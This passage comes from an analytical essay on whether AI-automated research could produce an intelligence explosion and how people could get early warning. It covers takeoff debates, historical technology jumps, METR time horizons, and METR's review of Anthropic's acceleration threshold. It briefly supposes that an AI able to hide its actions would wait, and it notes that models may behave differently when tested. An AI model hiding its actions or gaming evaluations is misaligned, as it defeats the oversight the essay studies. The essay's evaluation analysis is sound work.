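where R is research labour and K is computing power, both set to 1 today. A negative ρ means that a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. With ρ = −0.2 and unlimited researchers, the first term disappears and the pace rises to 2⁵ = 32 times today's, close to the figure of about 30 that Forethought gives. That would fit a decade of progress into four months. With ρ = −1, the limit is a mere doubling. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so this formula is compatible with almost any view of the bottleneck.

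Whether the limit matters depends largely on how big experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The limit would be much looser if small experiments predicted the results of large ones well enough, and AI researchers might get better at making such predictions.

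Tasks that AI can't do also limit how fast research can go. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The limit rises to 10 times at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research still produces an explosion. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.

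Some processes also take a long time however many researchers are available. If each large training run takes three months, only four rounds of training fit into a year. If effective compute ordinarily grows tenfold each year, progress at ten times that pace would multiply it by 10¹⁰ in one year, and each of the four rounds would have to contribute a factor of about 300. Developers could fit in more rounds by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining, or by making training faster, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

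Progress also needs room to continue. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after full automation, AI could improve efficiency by 6 to 16 factors of ten before hitting limits. This range was chosen for a simulation, not measured. At the recent rate of tenfold growth a year, it equals 6 to 16 years of progress.

METR can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and finds no overwhelming reason to expect that one would fizzle out. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. Chan and colleagues themselves say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

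### Lambert and Erdil

Some people expect a lot of automation but don't expect it to lead to superintelligence. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. He thinks AI could also take over pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for "our current class of models". This would make experiments far easier and models much cheaper to run, but he doesn't expect the automation to make models "dramatically different in nature".

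Lambert thinks researchers at AI companies see engineering speed up around them and assume the rest of their job will follow. Agents can optimise speed and cost because both are easy to measure, but he argued in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that the best researchers make many ideas work together without improving one measure at the expense of others. He recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of neural networks, generated enthusiasm during his doctorate but never changed his job.

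AutoML is a weak precedent, because it could only search a space of designs that people had defined. Later events weakened another of Lambert's arguments. In the March essay he thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, but six months later OpenAI had about that many agents solve a mathematics problem together. He could reply that, unlike a proof, an improvement to an AI system has no single checker. Neither point undermines his basic distinction between faster engineering and new kinds of model.

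In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of computers and little new real-world data could improve themselves by many factors of ten before the process stalled. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't good enough to be confident that they could, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

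Erdil's median is late even though he expects a lot from AI in the near future. He thinks that by next year it will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop. A late median is also consistent with a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. Someone can think that the loop will probably fail to take off, so that automation has to wait for more computers and data, but that it might succeed very soon.

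### Would the loop find a paradigm shift?

Even if AI research does become ten times as fast, the extra progress could consist entirely of refinements. Ord includes the algorithmic paradigm among the limits that might stop an explosion, since even an optimal neural network could fall far short of what some other kind of system would achieve with the same computing power. He also notes that when A measures efficiency, as it does in much of the recent work, the equations describe an explosion of *labour*, not of intelligence. A vast, cheap workforce of today's models might still do badly on tasks where there is no clear way to rate the results.

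Lambert worries that AI will make the industry extremely good at hill climbing (making a series of small improvements to one measure) without producing the new paradigms needed for continual learning or world models. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks that weaknesses such as poor data efficiency will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research.

Patel gives the most detailed argument for Kokotajlo's side. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so an AI that settles a thousand random conjectures only partly satisfies them. AI companies mostly want to know which training methods produce better models, and they have made great progress without much theory to explain it. Persistent trial and error is therefore more useful to them than to mathematicians, as is the ability to combine ideas from distant fields. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people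 could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers had already seen that attention could help networks handle long sequences and train in parallel.

This is plausible for the transformer, whose advantage over older networks showed even in very small training runs. An automated search would miss a design whose advantage appeared only in large runs. The example also relies on hindsight, because researchers in 2015 had many other promising combinations of known ideas to try.

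Suppose one idea in 1,000 could replace the transformer, and 90% of the good ideas and 2% of the bad ones pass a small experiment. If agents tested 10,000 ideas, 9 good ones and about 200 bad ones would pass, and the agents would need larger runs to tell them apart. AI makes ideas and code easy to produce, so computing power for those larger runs would become the main constraint.

People could also supply the ideas. Xu (许, 2026), in *前OpenAI研究副总裁*, reports an interview with Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI who has founded a company to automate AI research. Tworek thinks agents are still poor at open-ended exploration but carry out clear instructions very well. He believes the transformer has lasted because alternatives were too hard to try. Researchers had to write difficult code and then persuade a company to pay for a large run. His company is now using agents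 to write the code for abandoned designs, in search of one that can learn while in use. If he is right, an AI research loop that is good only at refinement could still speed up the next paradigm shift.

The more serious difficulty is knowing when a new method is better. In his reply to critics, Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that much of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. He answers that good measures exist, such as his video-game test or the number of open mathematics problems a system can solve, and that they don't depend on any one paradigm. He adds that real breakthroughs tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

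Patel's answer works for abilities that people already know are missing and can test quickly. Automated researchers don't need the taste to choose data efficiency as an important problem, because people have already chosen it. People may not need to know how the missing advances would work, but somebody has to know which abilities are missing and how to recognise them. Even with a clear target, agents have so far fallen well short of a training method that people recently invented, which was itself far from a paradigm shift.

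AI systems could be slow to solve continual learning because some of the tests may take months. An agent can test in an afternoon whether a new design learns the rules of a game, but it may have to wait six months to find out whether a system keeps improving at a job for that long without losing its old skills. That would allow only two rounds of testing a year, however many copies of the agent were available.

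## Whether progress would be gradual or sudden

If AI systems found the missing advances themselves, progress could become very fast without ever jumping above its trend. Discussions of "takeoff" (the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) often fail to separate how fast the trend is from whether progress jumps above it.

Suppose evaluators see a clear sign of danger when AI is still 12 months short of superintelligence at the current pace of progress. If the pace doubles, they have six months. If it becomes ten times as fast, they have about five weeks. The last column of the table adds a jump, or discontinuity, that skips six months' worth of progress at the current pace.

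| Pace after the signal | Lead time with no jump | Lead time with the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3 months |
| Ten times as fast | 5 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

Perfectly smooth progress at ten times the old pace leaves much less time than a large jump at the old pace.

Acceleration also makes the remaining time hard to judge. Suppose the remaining progress would take a year at the current pace, but the pace doubles each time AI advances by what would now take three months. The first half of the progress would then take four and a half months. An observer at that point might expect the second half to take as long, but it would take only about five weeks.

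The blogger Scott Alexander also argues in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* that continuous progress can be very fast. He compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. He is describing Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

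### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known case for gradual progress is Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even his "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval. According to Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

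Christiano's main argument is that weaker versions come first. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and if it is nearly as valuable and many people are trying, somebody will build it. If a company could raise money to build an AI able to take over the world, it could have raised half as much six months earlier to build one able to transform the world, and then earned enormous profits for those six months.

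Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the essay almost line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that there will be precursors but doubts they will matter much. He notes that a year before Bitcoin, nobody had a cryptocurrency that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

His clearest example of a tiny improvement greatly changing the result is a nuclear pile, where each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. A pile that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations if k is 0.999, but about 22 billion if k is 1.001.

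But k rose gradually as Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium. They measured the neutrons as they went, so they knew roughly which layer would start the reaction. People who monitor the right cause can get good warning of a sudden effect. For AI, the closest equivalent to k may be the returns to research effort, and current estimates fall on both sides of the critical value.

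Yudkowsky's other main example is evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans build spaceships, so he argues that a modest change must have made the rest of the brain far more useful. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI companies do select for usefulness and would adopt any easy change that greatly increased it. This is a good reply for changes that engineers already know how to make, but it is weaker for something like continual learning, which companies want and still lack.

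Yudkowsky also expects economic statistics to be a poor guide. Regulation would delay the use of moderately capable AI, and an AI that could hide most but not all of its actions would have reason to wait. Economic output could therefore stay on trend until very late.

Events since 2021 have partly supported Christiano's view. Weaker systems did come first, and they earn a lot of money. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But world output is still nowhere near doubling in four years, so Christiano's actual prediction remains open.

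### A different kind of algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks everyone is watching the wrong AI systems. In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different learning algorithm eventually will. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex. It has about 100 million similar units and is specified by a fairly small genome, yet the same design let people invent both farming and rockets. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train and run a human-level AI of this kind.

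The lack of warning follows from how such a system would learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate people. An algorithm that doesn't rely on imitation has to learn from scratch, and few people would pay attention until it could do something that language models can't. Byrnes thinks superintelligence would then be only zero to 30 person-years of research and zero to two years of calendar time away. At the low end, a single training run could reach it in a week.

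Most of the usual signals would fail in this case. Time horizons and benchmark scores would measure only language models. Inspectors at large data centres would miss the decisive experiments, which would be small and run elsewhere. Researchers would publish them without attracting much notice.

A critic who replied to the essay thinks early versions of a new algorithm would be inefficient. If an early version needed 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, it would first become useful on a large cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic also expects developers to combine the algorithm with language models to get results sooner, which would blend its gains into the existing trend. Another commenter adds that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it evolved. But people might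 copy the parts in a different order and have nothing that works until they add the last one.

Byrnes concedes that valuable ideas rarely go undiscovered for years, though wheels on suitcases were an exception. The upper end of his estimate also overlaps with his critic's estimate of six months to a few years.

They also disagree about how quickly an AI would pass through the human range. AISafety.info suggests that this range may be a small part of a much wider scale of ability, so a steadily improving AI would soon pass it. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a paper in a minor journal, but a rise from 66 to 200, also in a single year, would transform society.

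Board games give mixed evidence. One version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best player to better than any human between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. But chess programs took decades to go from beginner to champion. Byrnes's critic estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If general intelligence were similar, and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the same improvement would take one and a half to two and a half years.

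In a June 2026 note on an older essay, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes stands by his view but regrets the word "plateau". He points out that chess engines also keep improving and won't take over the world. His position is therefore hard to refute with benchmark scores. A better test, which he mentions in the 2025 essay, is whether groups of language models can build a company with a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. His expectation that language models will only be a helpful tool for finding the next paradigm looks weaker now that they prove famous conjectures.

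Even if he is right that a new paradigm is necessary, it need not be far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) considers how new the paradigm would have to be. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, the transformer from 2017 and reasoning models from 2024. An advance on the scale of reasoning models could come much sooner than one that replaced neural networks.

### Jumps in past technologies

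*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for jumps in the history of technology. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess programs. The researchers deliberately chose areas where they suspected a jump.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity. They counted jumps of at least ten years, classed those of at least 100 years as large, and judged which were robust, meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

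Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Six of them are:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
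| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump, but neither of the two AI trends did. Chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out, and AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

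Because of how the researchers chose the trends, 32% is more like an upper limit for technology in general than an estimate. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those were large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, which would make the share 8%.

The study also found that a given trend had a large, robust jump about once in 1,000 years, but that such jumps account for 14% of all the progress in the sample. The 14% is probably more relevant to the last stretch before superintelligence, since the question is how AI covers that distance, not what happens in a typical year.

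The results depend on how researchers extend the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the trend for warships had been speeding up, and extending it along an accelerating curve shrinks the jump to 11 or 13 years. AI progress could also be accelerating, so two people could look at the same new model and disagree about whether it was a jump.

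Some jumps happen when a slow improvement crosses a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who had tracked the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen the record coming. Similarly, if an AI system had excellent skills but no lasting memory, years of improvement might show up in its usefulness all at once when developers added the memory.

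Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the growth rate. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect less time afterwards, even if the jump itself did no harm.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports finding no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it treats the question as open. One of its reasons is that people spend more to reach a valuable threshold, so value for money should change more smoothly than performance. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar. If the danger from AI comes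 from its performance, smooth progress in value for money offers little reassurance.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero at simple arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

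Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. On one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored some of the same answers with partial credit, the jumps became smooth curves.

For example, if an answer has ten steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

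| Accuracy per step | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, the share of correct final answers rises more than fivefold. A forecaster who sees only the final answers has almost nothing to extrapolate from until quite late.

Such jumps in performance are real. A customer who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly gets little from a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, and a lot from one that does so 99% of the time. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that the improvement can be predictable if someone measures performance on the individual steps.

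Later work found that scoring doesn't fully explain sudden gains in ability. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even with measures that give partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when models without this fine-tuning would acquire it. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. The computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of four gives about ten months' warning. But the method works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

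### How fast time horizons are growing

The way errors compound over many steps also helps to explain the growth in METR's time horizons. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, that is enough for task length to grow exponentially.

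METR's 2025 study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster trend from 2024. By spring 2026, the doubling time since 2024 had fallen to roughly three months. The next table starts from 12 hours, about the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). The row for a one-month doubling time is hypothetical.

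| Doubling time | Until month-long tasks | Until year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 months | 52 months |
| 3 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |

All three rows describe smooth exponential growth, but a government that planned for the first and got the second would have two and a half years less to prepare for AI that can do year-long tasks.

Todd reports that many people expect the growth to become faster than exponential. An agent that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks may need little more to handle tasks of several months. A reader of his article objected that people don't work that way. A junior developer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project that takes years.

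### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, a gain that had previously taken the company about six months.

Anthropic estimated how much its progress had sped up by fitting two straight lines to its models' scores. If the lines meet at Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If they meet at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The larger estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

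Todd considered four explanations:

- chance, or Anthropic catching up with its competitors
- an unusually large increase in training computation
- general skills that make agents improve faster than exponentially
- AI that had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive

He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can't enlarge its models fivefold every two months. He doubted the last because he estimated that AI was then speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic also credited the gains it could identify to human research. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was back on the earlier trend, which fits the explanation based on size.

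Other people denied that there had been any jump, because Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend when they converted its score to Epoch AI's public scale. The conversion used Anthropic's own figures, so it was not independent evidence. The main difference was that they compared the model with the industry's trend instead of Anthropic's. Epoch AI's industry-wide trend of 14 points a year, extended from GPT-5's release in August 2025, gives about 159 for April 2026. Mythos Preview's converted score was 161, only about six weeks ahead of that trend, and Todd had heard that even this score was slightly too high. The model seems to have been a jump for Anthropic but close to the trend for the industry.

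Time horizons couldn't resolve this. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Even the interval around Opus 4.6's measured horizon was wider than the jump in question, spanning 3.6 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the recent pace.

AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, a jump of ten years of progress, is much too high for AI. Mythos Preview doesn't meet it, because six months of progress in two is a jump of only four months. If the time horizon doubles every three months, ten years of progress is a trillionfold increase. A jump of just one year would multiply the time horizon by 16 and could use up all the time people had to respond.

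The months since then have supported both sides. The industry trend from GPT-5 implies a score of about 165 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. But in its October assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the main reason was probably AI's help with research, an explanation Todd had doubted in spring. METR's comparison presumably includes Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show that progress would have sped up as much without that model.

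No well-known forecast seems to have predicted a break in Anthropic's trend for that spring. Before the model was announced, Cotra had written that she was underestimating AI capabilities again. Extending Epoch AI's trend line would have given nearly the right overall score, but it would not have shown how good the model would be at hacking, which alarmed people most.

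## What can be measured, and who gets to see it

People debating whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump in capability mostly had to rely on scores that Anthropic had calculated. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but only the developer knows how long its staff used it beforehand, how much it helped with their research and how good the next model is.

### Four early signals

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much AI research is automated and how well people oversee it. The signals most relevant to early warning fall into four groups.

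| Signal | What it would show | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | How close a company is to automating its research | The company | AI may do most tasks while people make the decisions that matter most |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | Whether AI's help leads to better methods | Mainly the company; outsiders can make rough estimates | Better data and larger training runs can look like better algorithms |
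| Capability index | Whether models are improving faster than before | Anyone, for released models | The result depends on the benchmarks and the trend line |
| Gap between internal and released models | How much progress the public hasn't seen | The company | A company may delay a release for reasons unrelated to capability |

The share of research done by AI has no standard unit, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest several indirect measures, such as the number of researchers and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. Another is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. A company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing spends 80% of its research budget on computing. If it doubles its computing budget just to enlarge its training runs, the figure rises to 89%, even though AI does no more of the research.

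Outsiders can calculate gains in algorithmic efficiency only if they know how much computation went into each model, which the leading companies seldom publish.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It shares few benchmarks with the public index, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* considers a straight trend line, a line with one bend, and several curves that keep getting steeper. The choice matters because a bent line and a steepening curve can fit the same few points but give very different forecasts for next year.

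The gap between internal and released models can completely hide an acceleration. Suppose progress inside a company has doubled from 14 index points a year to 28, and over the next year the company's delay before release grows from two months to eight. The public then sees only six months of internal progress that year, or 14 points, so the trend looks unchanged.

Anthropic's case was milder. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that progress across the released models alone could be explained as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. That explanation no longer fitted once evaluators added the internal models, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

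### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The internal models came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models.

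The dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees were especially useful because they let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. But METR worked only from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

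METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team shared this view.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
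| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

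METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean the speed-up is smaller than it looks. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the higher estimate could still be right. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is correct, since most of the benchmarks are internal.

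METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies it would have risen to 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

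Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to report that it had relied on redacted material and to describe broadly what was missing. Its terms were worse for a smaller review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing.

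Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to any competitor. It is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government agency that can protect trade secrets.

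### One threshold, from July to November

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the increase comes from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

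In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

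In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, in an amended filing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

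Anthropic could have been honest at every step and still have warned late. Nobody could measure the pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the company treated the threshold as uncrossed until it was convinced otherwise. If it had instead treated the threshold as crossed unless the evidence clearly put the pace below 2, the August figures would probably have been enough to count it as crossed.

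The definition also leaves a lot else to the company's judgement. "Observe or expect" allows the company to count a forecast, but doesn't specify how confident the forecast must be. The definition compares progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI's help, whereas METR used the rate over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than the rate over that period, METR's 1.9 becomes 1.6. This is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic had met its own definition, but the result also depends heavily on a baseline that the company helps to choose.

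METR's public judgement came almost four months after 15 July. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. The delay would have been longer without Anthropic's cooperation, since no outsider would have known what the private version contained. Anthropic made its plainest statements in filings for investors. Securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors about important risks, and Anthropic's voluntary policy has no comparable penalty.

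### Why tests make poor alarms

A company might avoid some of these judgements by using a test with a fixed pass mark, but a test stops being informative once models can do nearly everything in it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The forum user wunan pointed out in *wunan's shortform* that Anthropic had described all its AI research tests as close to saturation, which left very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

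Harder tests take longer to build and run, because the tasks are longer and fewer people can do them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Measurements may therefore be worst when evaluators most need them.

Scores also depend on the testers' setup, as with ARC-AGI-3, and on how much computation they allow. If a tester limits an agent to $100 of computation per task, the score shows only what the agent can do on that budget, and its developer may be willing to spend far more. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. A more useful report would give a model's score at several budgets and show whether it was still rising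 at the highest one. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

Companies can instead ask their staff how much AI helps them, but people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI helps now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

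Even an accurate answer about speed can exaggerate the benefit. METR's (2026) survey asked about speed and value separately, because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before. If a researcher who used to make one useful chart a day now makes ten charts in the same time, but only two are useful, chart-making is ten times as fast but only twice as valuable.

Anthropic's staff surveys have had more basic problems. METR's review of the company's February 2026 risk report found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low, but criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is what METR found later that year.

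A later survey suggested that Mythos Preview had made Anthropic staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for details such as what the survey question was and how long people spent on it. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.6. By October, Anthropic employees who voted with emoji in informal polls estimated their own speed-up at a factor of about 12 on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

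Such polls could still reveal a trend if people always exaggerated by the same amount. The company would also have to ask the same question of the same kinds of staff every few months, and publish the results even when they were embarrassing.

### Eight times as much code

Code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this increase implies about research. He stresses that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

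His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that both halves of the job matter equally:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varies how easily coding can substitute for other work, and assumes that researchers divide their time optimally. The table applies his equations to three cases, each with eight times as much code.

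| Can coding replace other work? | Code written per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
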